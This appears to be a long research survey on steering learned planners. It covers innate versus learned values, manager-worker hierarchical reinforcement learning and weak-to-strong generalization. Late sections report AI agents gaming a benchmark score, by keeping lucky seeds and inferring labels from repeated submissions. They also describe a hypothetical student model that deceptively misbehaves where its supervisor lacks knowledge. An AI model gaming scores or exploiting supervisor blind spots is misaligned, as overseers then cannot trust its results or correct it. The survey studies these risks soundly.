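Turner's case for learned values starts from what a genome can specify. *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* (2022) compares the genome to an engineer who wants an AI to value trees. The engineer cannot write a program in advance that finds the AI's concept of a tree, because nobody knows where in the network that concept will form during training. The genome has the same problem with the concept of death. It can specify a crude detector of cute faces, like the mouse's detector of diving birds, but Turner argues that it cannot specify a circuit that fires whenever a person thinks about dying, cheating on a partner or someone's status.

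One way around this problem would be for each concept to form in about the same place in everyone's brain. Turner answers that people born blind develop a very different layout of brain areas. A circuit that checked the usual place for the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet they care about other people. Turner put the chance that evolution had found some other way to reach these concepts at under 4 per cent, raised it to about 8 per cent after a conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and later lowered it to 3 per cent. These figures are his personal judgements, not calculated results.

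The most persuasive reply in the comments is that evolution did not have to find concepts in the cortex. Even organisms without brains find food and avoid danger, so working control circuits existed before there was a cortex to connect to them. The cortex then learned, among other things, to predict what those circuits would do to the body. Thinking about an armed stranger therefore sets off fear, even though no gene specifies where in the cortex that thought is represented. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed this, but asked for evidence that it extends to abstract concepts.

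Another commenter proposed what they called *proxy matching*. A newly hatched chick has a crude innate detector for large things that move and stay nearby, usually its parents. Part of its brain learns to recognise them in detail, and this recognition gradually replaces the detector. If a human or a glider is there at the critical time, the chick follows that instead. Turner objects to examples of this kind because a chick can see its parents. Nobody had named a simple proxy that would reliably pick out the thought "someone is cheating me".

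Turner's argument counts strongly against a hard-wired fear of the idea of death, but it does not refute Byrnes. Byrnes's predictors find the relevant activity separately in each brain, so the genome doesn't have to specify where it is. Turner and Byrnes also agree that people learn most of what they want. A commenter on *The heritability of human values* guessed that describing the innate reward circuits would take thousands of lines of outline code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions.

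### An experiment that could separate them

The remaining dispute is whether a learned value survives once the drives stop supporting it. In Byrnes's model too, a learned value can last for years if no innate signal overrides it, so waiting to see if it fades is not a fair test. The informative cases are those where acting on the value repeatedly brings unpleasant signals from innate circuits and no pleasant ones.

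Suppose each such experience removes a tenth of the remaining value. A value of 10 then falls to about 1.2 after twenty experiences, which takes about three weeks for someone who has one every day and two decades for someone who arranges to have only one a year. People who can choose their surroundings could therefore hold values that look independent even if Byrnes is right.

Hunger strikers cannot settle whether people can act against their drives, because they get plenty of approval from comrades and supporters. A person who secretly keeps a difficult promise would be a better test. But a defender of Byrnes could say that this person imagines being admired, and that in his model imagined approval is rewarding too. If researchers may name the responsible drive after seeing the behaviour, no behaviour can refute the theory.

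They could test it by specifying the drive and the cells behind it in advance. Chen and Macosko cite work in rodents in which stimulating particular cells produced the experience of social isolation. Experimenters could train hungry mice until they reliably gave up food for company, and then silence those cells. If loneliness was driving the choice, the mice should quickly switch to food, much as salt-deprived rats changed their response to a lever. If they kept choosing company for weeks, that would favour Turner and Pope's view, provided the mice would also learn a new route to their companion, since repeating the old route might only be a habit.

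## Slow managers and fast workers in hierarchical reinforcement learning

Programmers can change either the goal system or the planner in an artificial agent and leave the other alone, whereas nobody can give a mouse a larger cortex without affecting its hypothalamus. In *hierarchical reinforcement learning*, a manager sets subgoals, usually at long intervals, and a worker acts at every step to reach them. This resembles cascade control, except that both the manager and the worker have to learn.

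According to *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), a survey of the field, "feudal" managers choose the worker's subgoals to maximise the environment's reward. The reward therefore steers the worker through the manager. In some designs the worker never receives the environment's reward, so its goals come only from the manager.

### Two rules from 1993

In *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1993) tested the idea on a 32-by-32 maze. They divided the maze into quarters, then each quarter into quarters, and so on, and gave every region a manager. A manager could order the level below to move north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal inside the current region. Only the lowest level moved the agent between squares.

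Under the rule of *reward hiding*, a manager rewards the level below for carrying out its order, whether or not the order was good. If the order is "east" and the goal is to the north, the worker earns its full reward for going east and nothing for going north, even if it reaches the goal. This lets the lower levels become good at going east before any level has found the goal.

Under the other rule, *information hiding*, each level gets only the information it needs. A manager gets the agent's region but not its exact square, and a worker doesn't get the order its manager received from above. The program also updates a manager's estimates only when the lower levels carried out its order. Otherwise, when a manager ordered "east" and the agent moved north, the result would distort the manager's estimate for going east.

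At first, the feudal system was slower than an ordinary learner because it wasted moves on impossible orders, but it later became much faster. Dayan and Hinton then moved the goal, which tested how the system handled change. It was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because the lower levels had already learned to navigate. The researchers made little effort to tune either learner, so the comparison is rough.

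They also admit some drawbacks. A worker has to learn to carry out every order its manager might give, including useless ones. Region boundaries sometimes led the agent north when the southern route was shorter. More seriously, if what happens next depends on the exact square and the manager sees only the region, the manager's task may have no solution.

### Subgoals as directions

Vezhnevets, Osindero and colleagues (2017), in *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, replaced compass orders with learned ones. Their manager turns the screen of a video game into a list of numbers, s, and sets a goal, g, which is a direction in which that list should change. The worker's reward for following the manager is

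r = (1/c) Σ cos(sₜ − sₜ₋ᵢ, gₜ₋ᵢ), summed over i = 1 to c

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between two directions, which is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. With c = 10, the formula compares the change since each of the last ten steps with the goal set at that step, then averages the results. A worker that always moved at 45 degrees to its goals would receive a reward of about 0.71, however far it moved.

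Vezhnevets and colleagues relaxed reward hiding by having their worker maximise R + αr, where R is the game's own reward, r is the reward for following the manager, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. If α is 0.5, the worker benefits from a detour that loses a total of 1 unit of r but earns one game point. A version without R performed worse, so the freedom to depart from the manager's goals was useful, presumably because those goals were sometimes too coarse.

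The goal enters the worker's network through a multiplication with no constant term, so the worker can't learn a fixed substitute for it. This guarantees the manager some influence, but the worker may still not follow the goal. To see the effect of individual goals, the researchers recorded several from Seaquest, a submarine game, and gave the worker one of them for a whole episode. Different goals kept the submarine in different areas, and one made it surface for air.

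The system did best in games where reward was rare. In Montezuma's Revenge, which requires a long run of correct moves before the first points, it solved the first room in under 200 million steps, while a network without a manager needed more than 300 million. But in Breakout and Seaquest, the network without a manager scored higher.

### Relabelling old subgoals

The manager in FeUdal Networks sets a goal at every step, and the worker follows the sum of the recent ones, so the manager is not very slow. Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, built a manager that sets subgoals several steps apart. Their system, HIRO, controls a simulated four-legged robot. Each subgoal is a change in the position of the robot's body and limbs, and the worker's reward is the negative of the robot's distance from the resulting target.

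A manager's old records become misleading as its worker learns. Suppose the manager once set a subgoal of five metres east and a clumsy worker covered only one. After the worker learns to cover all five, the record no longer shows what that subgoal leads to. HIRO therefore replaces the subgoal in the record. It compares ten candidates: the original, the change that actually occurred, and eight random variations on that change. It picks the one most likely to make the present worker take the recorded actions, which here would probably be about one metre east.

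HIRO reached the end of a maze in 99 per cent of trials. On another task, it crossed a chasm by first pushing a block into it in 66 per cent of trials. Without relabelling, it still did well on the easier tasks but clearly worse on those where the robot had to move blocks. Another remedy is to train the worker first and then freeze it. This helped on a simple apple-gathering task but hurt performance on the harder navigation tasks, where the worker had to learn new movements along the way.

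Any goal system whose planner keeps improving would have a similar problem. A signal that produced one behaviour last year may produce another now, so the goal system has to detect the change or rely on something that translates its signals for the planner.

### Goals in a learned world model

*Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes Director, a system whose manager and worker share a world model. Director compresses what the agent has seen into 1,024 numbers. Choosing that many numbers as a goal would be hard for a manager, so another network learns a code of eight symbols with eight options each. Every eight steps, the manager picks a code, the network expands it into a full description of a situation, and the worker tries to reach that situation.

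Director learned to solve four mazes in which a simulated robot had only a first-person camera and sensors for its own body, and got no reward until it touched the goal. An ordinary learner with a similar world model solved only the smallest maze, even with an added bonus for exploration. Director also learned a wide range of other games and control tasks, although its standard worker never received the task's reward. Giving the worker some of that reward let Director match the ordinary learner on tasks that don't need long plans.

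The world model can also turn a goal back into an image. In the survival game Crafter, these images showed the manager setting goals with more wood and stone in the inventory, and then, as night fell, goals of hiding in a cave or on a small island.

### How much a subgoal specifies

Suppose a manager chooses one of 16 directions every ten steps, sending the worker 4 bits (log₂ 16) each time. If the worker chooses among 18 actions at every step, as in some Atari games, specifying its ten actions takes about 42 bits (10 × log₂ 18). There are about 3.6 trillion possible ten-step sequences, so each direction leaves about 220 billion open on average. The worker uses its observations to narrow these down, so it supplies most of the variety that Ashby's law requires.

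These figures are upper limits, since a well-trained worker has few sensible options at most steps. The channel can also be wider, as in Director, where the manager can send up to 24 bits every eight steps, compared with about 33 bits for eight choices among 18 actions.

Sixteen directions are of little use if none of them corresponds to what the task requires. Nachum, Gu and colleagues (2018), in *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, put a limit on how much reward a coarse set of subgoals can lose. For any behaviour lasting c steps, find the subgoal that makes the worker produce the most similar results. Let ε be the mismatch in the worst case, from 0 for identical results to 1 for results with no overlap. After some simplification, their bound is

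loss ≤ Cε, with C = 2γRₘₐₓ / ((1 − γ)(1 − γᶜ))

The loss is how much less total reward the best manager gets with these subgoals than it would if it could call for any behaviour directly. Rₘₐₓ is the largest possible reward or penalty in one step, and γ is the discount on later rewards.

With γ = 0.99 and Rₘₐₓ = 1, totals range from −100 to 100, so no manager can lose more than 200. If the manager chooses at every step, C is 19,800, and a mismatch of 1 per cent allows a loss of 198, almost the maximum. If it chooses every ten steps, C is about 2,070, and the same mismatch allows a loss of about 21. The longer interval helps because the manager makes fewer imperfect choices. However, keeping the mismatch to 1 per cent is harder for ten-step behaviours than for single actions.

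The bound is pessimistic because the worst case may be a behaviour that no task needs, such as walking in small circles. It also lets us describe the problem with Conitzer's ants precisely. They had no concept of science, so ε was large for behaviour that mattered.

### Exploration and control

A hierarchical agent may learn faster than an ordinary one for reasons that have little to do with steering. In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied four robot tasks that hierarchical systems could learn but on which ordinary agents made little progress. They trained an ordinary agent on both its own experience and experience collected by HIRO, a hierarchical system. When training used rewards summed over several steps, this agent matched HIRO on three of the tasks and did slightly worse on the fourth.

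They then removed the manager. One replacement used five ordinary agents and put a randomly chosen one in control for several steps at a time. Another switched between an agent that sought reward and one that headed for random places. Each matched the hierarchy on all but one task. The managers had helped mostly by making the robot try sustained movements during training, so it found rewards that jittery, step-by-step experiments would have missed.

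Their study did not test whether a hierarchy adapts better when the task changes. That question matters more for steering, and Dayan and Hinton thought the feudal design was most likely to be useful in that situation.

If long commitments mainly help exploration, a manager need not remain slow after training. Liu and Jing (2026), in *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, separate the schedule a manager trains for from the one it runs on. In their small grid example, every step costs one point:

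| Schedule the manager trained for | Runs each subtask to its end | Reconsiders at every step |
|---|---|---|
| Run each subtask to its end | −12 | −11 |
| Reconsider at every step | −14 | −8 |

Letting the slow-trained manager step in more often improves the result by only one point, while training it for the faster schedule adds three more. A manager that has learned to rely on frequent corrections does worst when it has to wait. Liu and Jing prove that in a two-level hierarchy, a manager that is optimal for its own schedule never does worse by reconsidering at every step. This guarantee can fail with more levels, because the levels may have different rewards.

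*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a compromise in which events such as a low battery or a shrinking safety margin prompt the manager to act. The manager can then stay idle most of the time and still act in time, provided that something detects the events quickly and reliably. The mouse's detector of diving birds does a similar job. The book also notes that when a hierarchy fails, it is hard to tell whether the manager chose a poor goal or the worker carried out a good one badly.

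Other recent work stays closer to HIRO and Director. *S3* (2026) keeps HIRO's relative subgoals and tries to choose ones with more predictable results. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) plans at several timescales because a search at a single timescale produces short-sighted solutions and accumulates prediction errors. The program takes an image of the desired situation and searches for actions whose predicted outcome resembles it, so a new image changes the behaviour without retraining.

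### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, applied the two-speed idea to puzzles, taking inspiration from brain regions that work at different timescales. A fast module updates its state several times, then a slow module updates once and gives the fast one a new starting point. The model has only 27 million parameters and was trained on about 1,000 examples. It scored 40.3 per cent on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured-grid puzzles, compared with 34.5 per cent for o3-mini-high, a much larger model from OpenAI.

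ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, then tested which parts of the system mattered. Its analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, reports a score of 32 per cent on hidden puzzles, which is still impressive for the model's size. But when the researchers replaced the two modules with one ordinary network of the same size, it scored within about five points of the original on the public puzzles, using less computation. Feeding the model's answer back in for refinement mattered much more than the two-module design. One round of refinement during training added 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score.

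Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, simplified the design to a single tiny network. It solved 87.4 per cent of hard Sudoku puzzles, compared with 82.4 per cent for a version with separate fast and slow networks and twice the parameters. The original model had solved 55 per cent. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) likewise notes that the gains may come largely from repetition. Nachum and colleagues had found that separate networks helped their robots, but in their system one network chose where to go and the other moved the legs.

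Jolicoeur-Martineau explains the slow module's state as the current draft of the answer and the fast module's state as the intermediate work. If so, the slow module was not a goal system, because it held no target for the fast one to meet. The model's parameter count also understates how much computation it needs. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a network of this kind runs many times for each answer, so its computation does not shrink in proportion to its size.

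### Which part is larger?

The slow part of these systems is usually no smaller than the fast part. The manager and worker in FeUdal Networks each have a 256-unit recurrent network, and both modules of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model have four layers.

In several recent robot controllers, the slow part is much larger than the fast part. Helix, which the robotics company Figure announced in 2025, has a 7-billion-parameter model that interprets camera images and spoken requests seven to nine times a second. An 80-million-parameter model turns its output into movements 200 times a second. The slow model is nearly 90 times the size of the fast one. NVIDIA's GR00T N1, from the same year, also pairs a slower vision-and-language model with a faster one for movement.

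Engineers build robots this way because understanding "put the groceries away" takes broad knowledge, which requires a large network, and a large network is too slow to adjust a grip 200 times a second. The hypothalamus can stay small because the cortex holds this kind of knowledge. In a robot like Helix, the large slow module corresponds better to the cortex than to the hypothalamus, and the small fast one to the circuits that coordinate muscles. The goal comes from the person making the request.

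These robots show that a slow part can direct a fast one, but they are no evidence that a small part can direct a large one. None of the experiments described here tested whether a manager can keep directing a worker as the worker grows. HIRO comes closest because its worker improved during training, but its manager was learning at the same time.

### Workers built to obey

HIRO's design makes the worker cooperative rather than indifferent, even though the worker only maximises its reward. The program calculates that reward from the robot's actual position, and the worker can't change the calculation, so it can get more reward only by moving closer to the subgoal. Reward hiding removes another source of conflict by rewarding the worker only for following its orders. The learning method behind Nachum and colleagues' bound also assumes a worker that optimises the subgoal it receives.

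Even such a worker is trained only on what the formula measures. HIRO's formula measures the position of the robot's body and limbs, so a worker could knock over everything on the way to its target without losing any reward. Director leaves more room for error, because its worker trains inside the world model and might learn to reach states that the model wrongly represents as close to the goal.

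Hafner and colleagues say that *reward hacking*, earning reward without doing what the designers intended, will need attention as hierarchical systems become more powerful. They suggest that a person or an automated observer could watch the manager's goals, which Director turns into images. But the images show only what the manager requested, and a worker with rival goals could do something else.

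## Training a strong model on a weaker model's judgements

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) kept a supervisor fixed and enlarged the learner, a test missing from the work on managers and workers. They had a small language model judge thousands of examples, some of them wrongly, and trained a much larger model on those judgements. The small model stood in for people, who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

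A strong student that copied its weak supervisor exactly would perform no better than the supervisor. Burns and colleagues hoped the student would do better because a large pretrained model has already learned so much. If it can write complicated code, for example, it probably also represents whether that code does what the user asked. The supervisor would then only have to indicate the intended task, and the student could work out the details.

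### The experiment

For each task, the researchers trained three models:

1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. This was the weak supervisor, and they used it to label a fresh set of examples.
2. They fine-tuned a larger pretrained model, the strong student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. Its score is the *ceiling*.

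The performance gap recovered (PGR) is then

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor answers 60 per cent of test questions correctly, the student 75 per cent and the ceiling model 90 per cent, the PGR is 15/30, or 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, and one that matches the ceiling model has a PGR of 1.

A more accurate student can have a lower PGR. In a side experiment on image recognition, the supervisor was AlexNet, an old network that was right 56.6 per cent of the time. One student reached 60.7 per cent out of a possible 63.7, for a PGR of 0.58. A more capable student reached 64.2 per cent, but its PGR was only 0.42 because it could have reached 74.9 per cent.

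The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family. Pretraining the largest used about ten million times as much computing power as pretraining the smallest. There were three kinds of task. The first was 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text, all turned into yes-or-no questions. The second was finding the best move in a chess puzzle. The third was reward modelling, which here meant predicting which of two chatbot replies a person had preferred.

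### Results by task

Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins.

| Task | PGR with ordinary fine-tuning | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | PGR rises | A confidence term |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the weakest supervisors, above 0.4 when the gap is small | PGR falls | Intermediate supervisors |
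| Reward modelling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Roughly constant | Extra training on the conversations |

The result of the growth test therefore depends on the task. The poor result for reward modelling matters most for steering, because a reward model is meant to represent a goal for another system to pursue. In chess, some students trained by very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without fine-tuning.

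The confidence term in the table changes what the student trains towards. In place of the supervisor's label, the target becomes a mixture:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's label + α × student's own answer

Suppose the supervisor gives a 30 per cent probability that an answer is right, while the student's own prediction rounds to "yes". For the largest students, α, the weight on the student's own prediction, is 0.75, so the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83. This trains the student towards "yes", although the supervisor's judgement favoured "no". α rose gradually from zero over the first fifth of training, so the supervisor had most influence at the start.

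With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language benchmarks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. It did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students. Three-quarters of the training signal comes from the student itself, which helps if the student's confident answers are about the same thing as the supervisor's labels and does harm otherwise.

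In *bootstrapping*, the remedy used for chess, the supervisor trains a slightly larger model, which trains a larger one again, and so on up to the final student, instead of training the final student directly. Bootstrapping helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all on reward modelling. For reward modelling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without any information about which replies people preferred, raised the PGR by roughly 0.1 to 0.2.

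### Why a student can beat its teacher

A child sorting film reviews into positive and negative might get many of the sarcastic ones wrong. If a language model trained on the child's labels already represents whether a reviewer liked a film, it can match most of the labels with that concept alone. To match the rest, it would have to learn what confuses children about sarcasm. With limited training, it will probably learn to label reviews by whether the reviewer liked the film, and pick up few of the child's mistakes.

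The measurements by Burns and colleagues fit this explanation. Larger students agreed with their supervisors' mistakes less often than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to copy them. When the gap between student and supervisor was large, accuracy often rose early in training and then fell as the student began to learn the mistakes. On the language benchmarks, stopping training when accuracy peaked would have added about 0.15 to the final PGR, but finding that point requires correct labels.

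The team also examined the students with a *linear probe*, a simple formula that reads an answer from a network's internal activity. Probes fitted with correct labels were right 72 per cent of the time on the original pretrained models and 78 per cent after fine-tuning on weak labels, so training on partly wrong labels had made the right answer easier to read. Models fully fine-tuned on correct labels were right 82 per cent of the time.

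### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, turned the intuition into a theorem. They measure the difference between two sets of answers by the average squared distance between them, and call the difference between student and supervisor the *misfit*. Their result is

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

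Suppose two questions both have the true answer 10, and the student can only give the same answer to both. The supervisor answers 13 and 9, so its squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5. The student fits these labels best by answering 11 both times. Its misfit is 4, because it is 2 away from each label, and its error is 1, the most the bound allows. Because the student can't copy the difference between 13 and 9, it avoids most of the supervisor's error.

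The proof uses the same geometry. If we treat each set of answers as a point in space, the student's point is the one nearest to the supervisor's among those it can reach. When the reachable points form a convex set (one that contains the straight line between any two of its points) and the truth is one of them, the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the truth form an angle of at least 90 degrees. Pythagoras' theorem then gives the inequality.

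The bound requires that the student finds the best fit and that it can represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues show that when these conditions nearly hold, the bound gains small error terms. In a test on predicting a chemical property of molecules, the simple formula put the best student's error at no more than 0.90, but the actual error was 1.07. The formula still identified the best of eight students. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the idea to classification, which the original theorem did not cover.

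Disagreement is not a sign of improvement without those conditions. When Charikar and colleagues had the better model supervise the worse one, the misfit matched how much accuracy the student had lost. Anyone can measure the misfit without knowing the right answers, but they cannot tell from it alone whether the student has improved or got worse.

The supervisor's accuracy can also be a misleading guide to the student's. In the two-question example, a supervisor that answers 12 and 12 has an error of 4, and the student can copy it perfectly, so its error is also 4. A supervisor that answers 13 and 7 has an error of 9, yet the student answers 10 both times and is right. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) proves more generally that students that learn by linear methods inherit only the errors they can represent. In one of its examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in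 two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other.

Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data cannot always settle which supervisor to use, however much of it there is. A limited number of correct labels can settle it, and how many are needed depends on how many questions about the supervisors remain open, not on the size of the student. This is useful for a small goal system, which might be able to make a few careful judgements even if it cannot make thousands.

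### What pretraining supplies

The explanations so far assume that the student begins with something useful. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study a student that doesn't. In their mathematical model, the concept to be learned is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and the student has to turn towards it. A student that starts in a random direction is almost at right angles to the target. In 10,000 dimensions, the typical correlation between them is about 0.01. Yao and colleagues show that, for hard concepts, such a student learns essentially nothing from a realistic number of examples, even when every label is correct.

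Pretraining gives the student a better start by finding the directions along which the data vary most. If one of these is close enough to the target, weak labels can pull the student closer still. Progress then stops at a level that the supervisor's bias helps to set. After long training, the bound on the squared distance from the target is

(a term for the size of the training steps) + 2φ²/μ²

where φ limits how far the supervisor's mistakes can pull the student off course, and μ is the strength of the pull towards the truth. Smaller training steps shrink the first term but leave the second alone. If φ is a fifth of μ, the second term is 0.08, which corresponds to an angle of about 16 degrees from the target. Halving the bias cuts the term to 0.02 and the angle to about 8 degrees.

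Yao and colleagues tested this on real models, using 154 saved copies of one language model and 317 of another, taken at different points in pretraining. They fine-tuned each copy on labels from a model with about a billion parameters, which judged whether replies were helpful or harmless. The earliest copies failed to beat their supervisor, but later ones did, and their accuracy then levelled off and fluctuated. This is another kind of growth test, because the student's knowledge grew while its size and its supervisor stayed the same.

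*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) makes a weaker assumption, that the student has learned roughly where a concept lies, as a small region of a much larger space, but not its exact direction. The student can find that direction from the supervisor's outputs, and the number of examples needed depends on the size of the region. The supervisor's error again limits the final accuracy. Under the paper's assumptions, the training also leaves the student's other concepts nearly intact, whereas ordinary fine-tuning can damage those that resemble the target. This would help a goal system that needs to change one thing about its planner.

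A student can outperform its teacher for reasons other than pretraining. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyses a teacher and student with the same capacity and training method. The student can still outperform the teacher if it gets an intermediate number of labels. With too few it learns too little, and with too many it can reproduce the teacher's errors. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also warns against training too long on weak labels. Extra labels from a biased supervisor can make the student worse, whereas in the data-rate theorem extra bits from an accurate sensor never make control worse.

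### Nine Claude agents look for better methods

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues in which AI agents worked on the problem. The supervisor had half a billion parameters and the student had 4 billion, and both came from the Qwen family of open models. The main task was again to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred.

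Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, which came to 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. Each began with a different vague suggestion, such as looking at the student's internal activity, and they shared their findings on a forum. They reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without separate starting points soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

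The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some exploited this by training from many random starting points and keeping the luckiest result. Some changed a single answer, resubmitted, and inferred the correct label from whether the score went up. On a coding task, the student was supposed to judge whether programs were correct, but agents ran the programs instead. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks. They disqualified the cheating they detected, but repeated scoring still lets a method adapt to the particular test questions, so the 0.97 is probably somewhat too high. In steering terms, the agents behaved like indifferent planners with PGR as their signal.

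Results on new tasks are better evidence. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on judging mathematics and 0.47 on judging code, after the researchers adjusted its settings but not its design. The second method they tried reached 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code.

The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, a production model, using Anthropic's own training system. The method asks the student each question in several ways, uses the answers to estimate which weak labels are wrong, and trains on the corrected labels. It had a PGR of 0.78 on the small models, but on Sonnet 4 it improved the score by only half a point, which is within the noise. It was the agents' most effective method according to Anthropic's summary, but one of the best according to the technical report, and the method that scored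 0.97 was apparently not tested on Sonnet 4. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out the larger model's preferences because they only asked it to choose "A" or "B" without reasoning first. One attempt is not enough to show that such methods fail on large models, but there is no evidence yet that they work.

### A direction that needs only a sign

One of the agents' methods, with a PGR of 0.93, shows how little a supervisor may need to contribute. It works in five steps:

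1. Show the pretrained student each pair of replies in both orders, and record its internal activity.
2. Search that activity for a direction that gives consistent answers. If it puts the chance that the first reply is better at 80 per cent, it should say 20 per cent when the replies change places. This step uses no labels.
3. Compare the direction's answers with the supervisor's labels. If they disagree on most pairs, reverse the direction.
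4. Choose training examples mainly from the pairs where the direction and the supervisor agree, and fine-tune the student briefly on them.
5. Make small random changes to the student and move it towards those that make its answers more confident and more consistent, again without labels. Repeat the whole procedure 16 times and combine the results.

The third step is necessary because a direction that always scores the worse reply higher is just as consistent as one that always scores the better reply higher, so consistency alone can be used to find the line but not to tell which end of it is good. Yao and colleagues' theory has the same ambiguity and also uses weak labels to resolve it.

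Even a poor supervisor can reliably choose the direction's sign, which takes only one bit. If the supervisor is right 60 per cent of the time, with independent errors, and the direction is always right once it has the correct sign, a majority vote over 101 pairs gives the correct sign about 98 per cent of the time. The supervisor contributes more than one bit in the full method, since its labels also affect the fourth step, but most of what the student does well must come from its pretraining. This resembles Herd's proposal, in which a developer signals "that!" when the learner has the right concept in mind.

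Training on labels also gives the supervisor a simple way to change its target. If the supervisor reversed all its labels and the training were repeated, the student should come to prefer the worse replies. The student would pass that change test even if the supervisor did not understand what makes a reply good.

The second step is the weak point. A preference for the longer reply also stays perfectly consistent when the replies are swapped. If the search found that preference, and the supervisor tended to choose long replies, it would pass the sign check. Because the supervisor contributes so little, there are few chances to detect that the student has found the wrong concept.

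### Errors the student can copy

Burns and colleagues tested an extreme case by adding the supervisor's verdict to each question as an opinion. The labels were as accurate as before, but the student could now match them by repeating that opinion. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002, and with the confidence term it fell from about 0.8 to 0.05.

The team also tested less artificial errors. They made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different mistakes, and the students' PGR varied widely. Random mistakes did little harm because there was no pattern to learn. When all the mistakes were on the longest questions, the students quickly learned the pattern. *Trust Functions* (2026), which tries to teach students which weak labels to rely on, adds that confident mistakes do the most damage when the new cases differ from the training examples.

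Human supervisors may get worse results than the small models did in these experiments. The students had no particular practice at predicting a small language model's mistakes, but a model pretrained on human writing has had a lot of practice at predicting people, including their mistakes. It might learn to give the answer a person would approve of instead of the right one. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason.

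### Goals the student does not represent

A supervisor that works by pointing also needs the planner to have the concepts it points to. Conitzer's ants lacked concepts that their helpers had, but here the planner is the one missing concepts. The earliest checkpoints in Yao and colleagues' study are an example. The second method that Anthropic tried on new tasks is another, because it relied on the student's own first guesses. Those guesses were much poorer for code than for mathematics, and the method failed on code.

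Burns and colleagues worried that their language tasks were too easy, because people discuss similar questions online and the students had probably read some of the discussion. A system learning something no human knows would have no such text to draw on. The image experiment is somewhat reassuring, since the students recovered about half the gap without having seen any image labels during pretraining, though they had seen plenty of images. Nobody has shown that weak labels can install a goal for which the student has no related concept, and the theory suggests that this would take far more examples or far better ones.

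Reward modelling may be a milder case of the same problem. People judge a chatbot's reply on a mixture of accuracy, tone, length and much else, and a pretrained model may not represent this mixture as a single concept. That would explain why extra training on the conversations helped, though Burns and colleagues list the poor result on reward modelling as an open question.

### Where the supervisor cannot judge

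The student's failures described so far involved no deception. A student can also learn the right behaviour in the cases its supervisor understands and do something else in the rest, with or without deception. Chess puzzles provide an example without deception. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy puzzles, with correct answers. The models improved on somewhat harder puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse.

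*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2024) considers the possibility that the student deliberately exploits gaps in its supervisor's knowledge. In its example, the student detects during training that the supervisor does not recognise amphetamine, infers that the supervisor won't recognise methamphetamine either, and misbehaves when methamphetamine comes up. The student behaves well wherever the supervisor has knowledge, so the supervisor's labels give no reason to correct it.

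A high PGR would not rule this out. If the supervisor is right 80 per cent of the time, the ceiling is 100 per cent, and the student is wrong only on the 3 per cent of cases where it has learned that the supervisor is ignorant, its PGR is 17/20, or 0.85. In real use, nobody would have the correct labels needed to calculate that figure. Watching the student's behaviour after training might catch some of these cases, but only if the watcher can recognise them.

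Burns and colleagues' plan for aligning more capable systems assumes that pretrained models have no long-term goals of their own and so no reason to deceive. This excludes a planner that opposes the goal system. Their experiments also end once the student has learned to judge, without using its judgements as a reward for training another model. Such training would have rewarded that model for finding any errors that remained in the judgements.

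## Strong planners optimising against a fixed reward model

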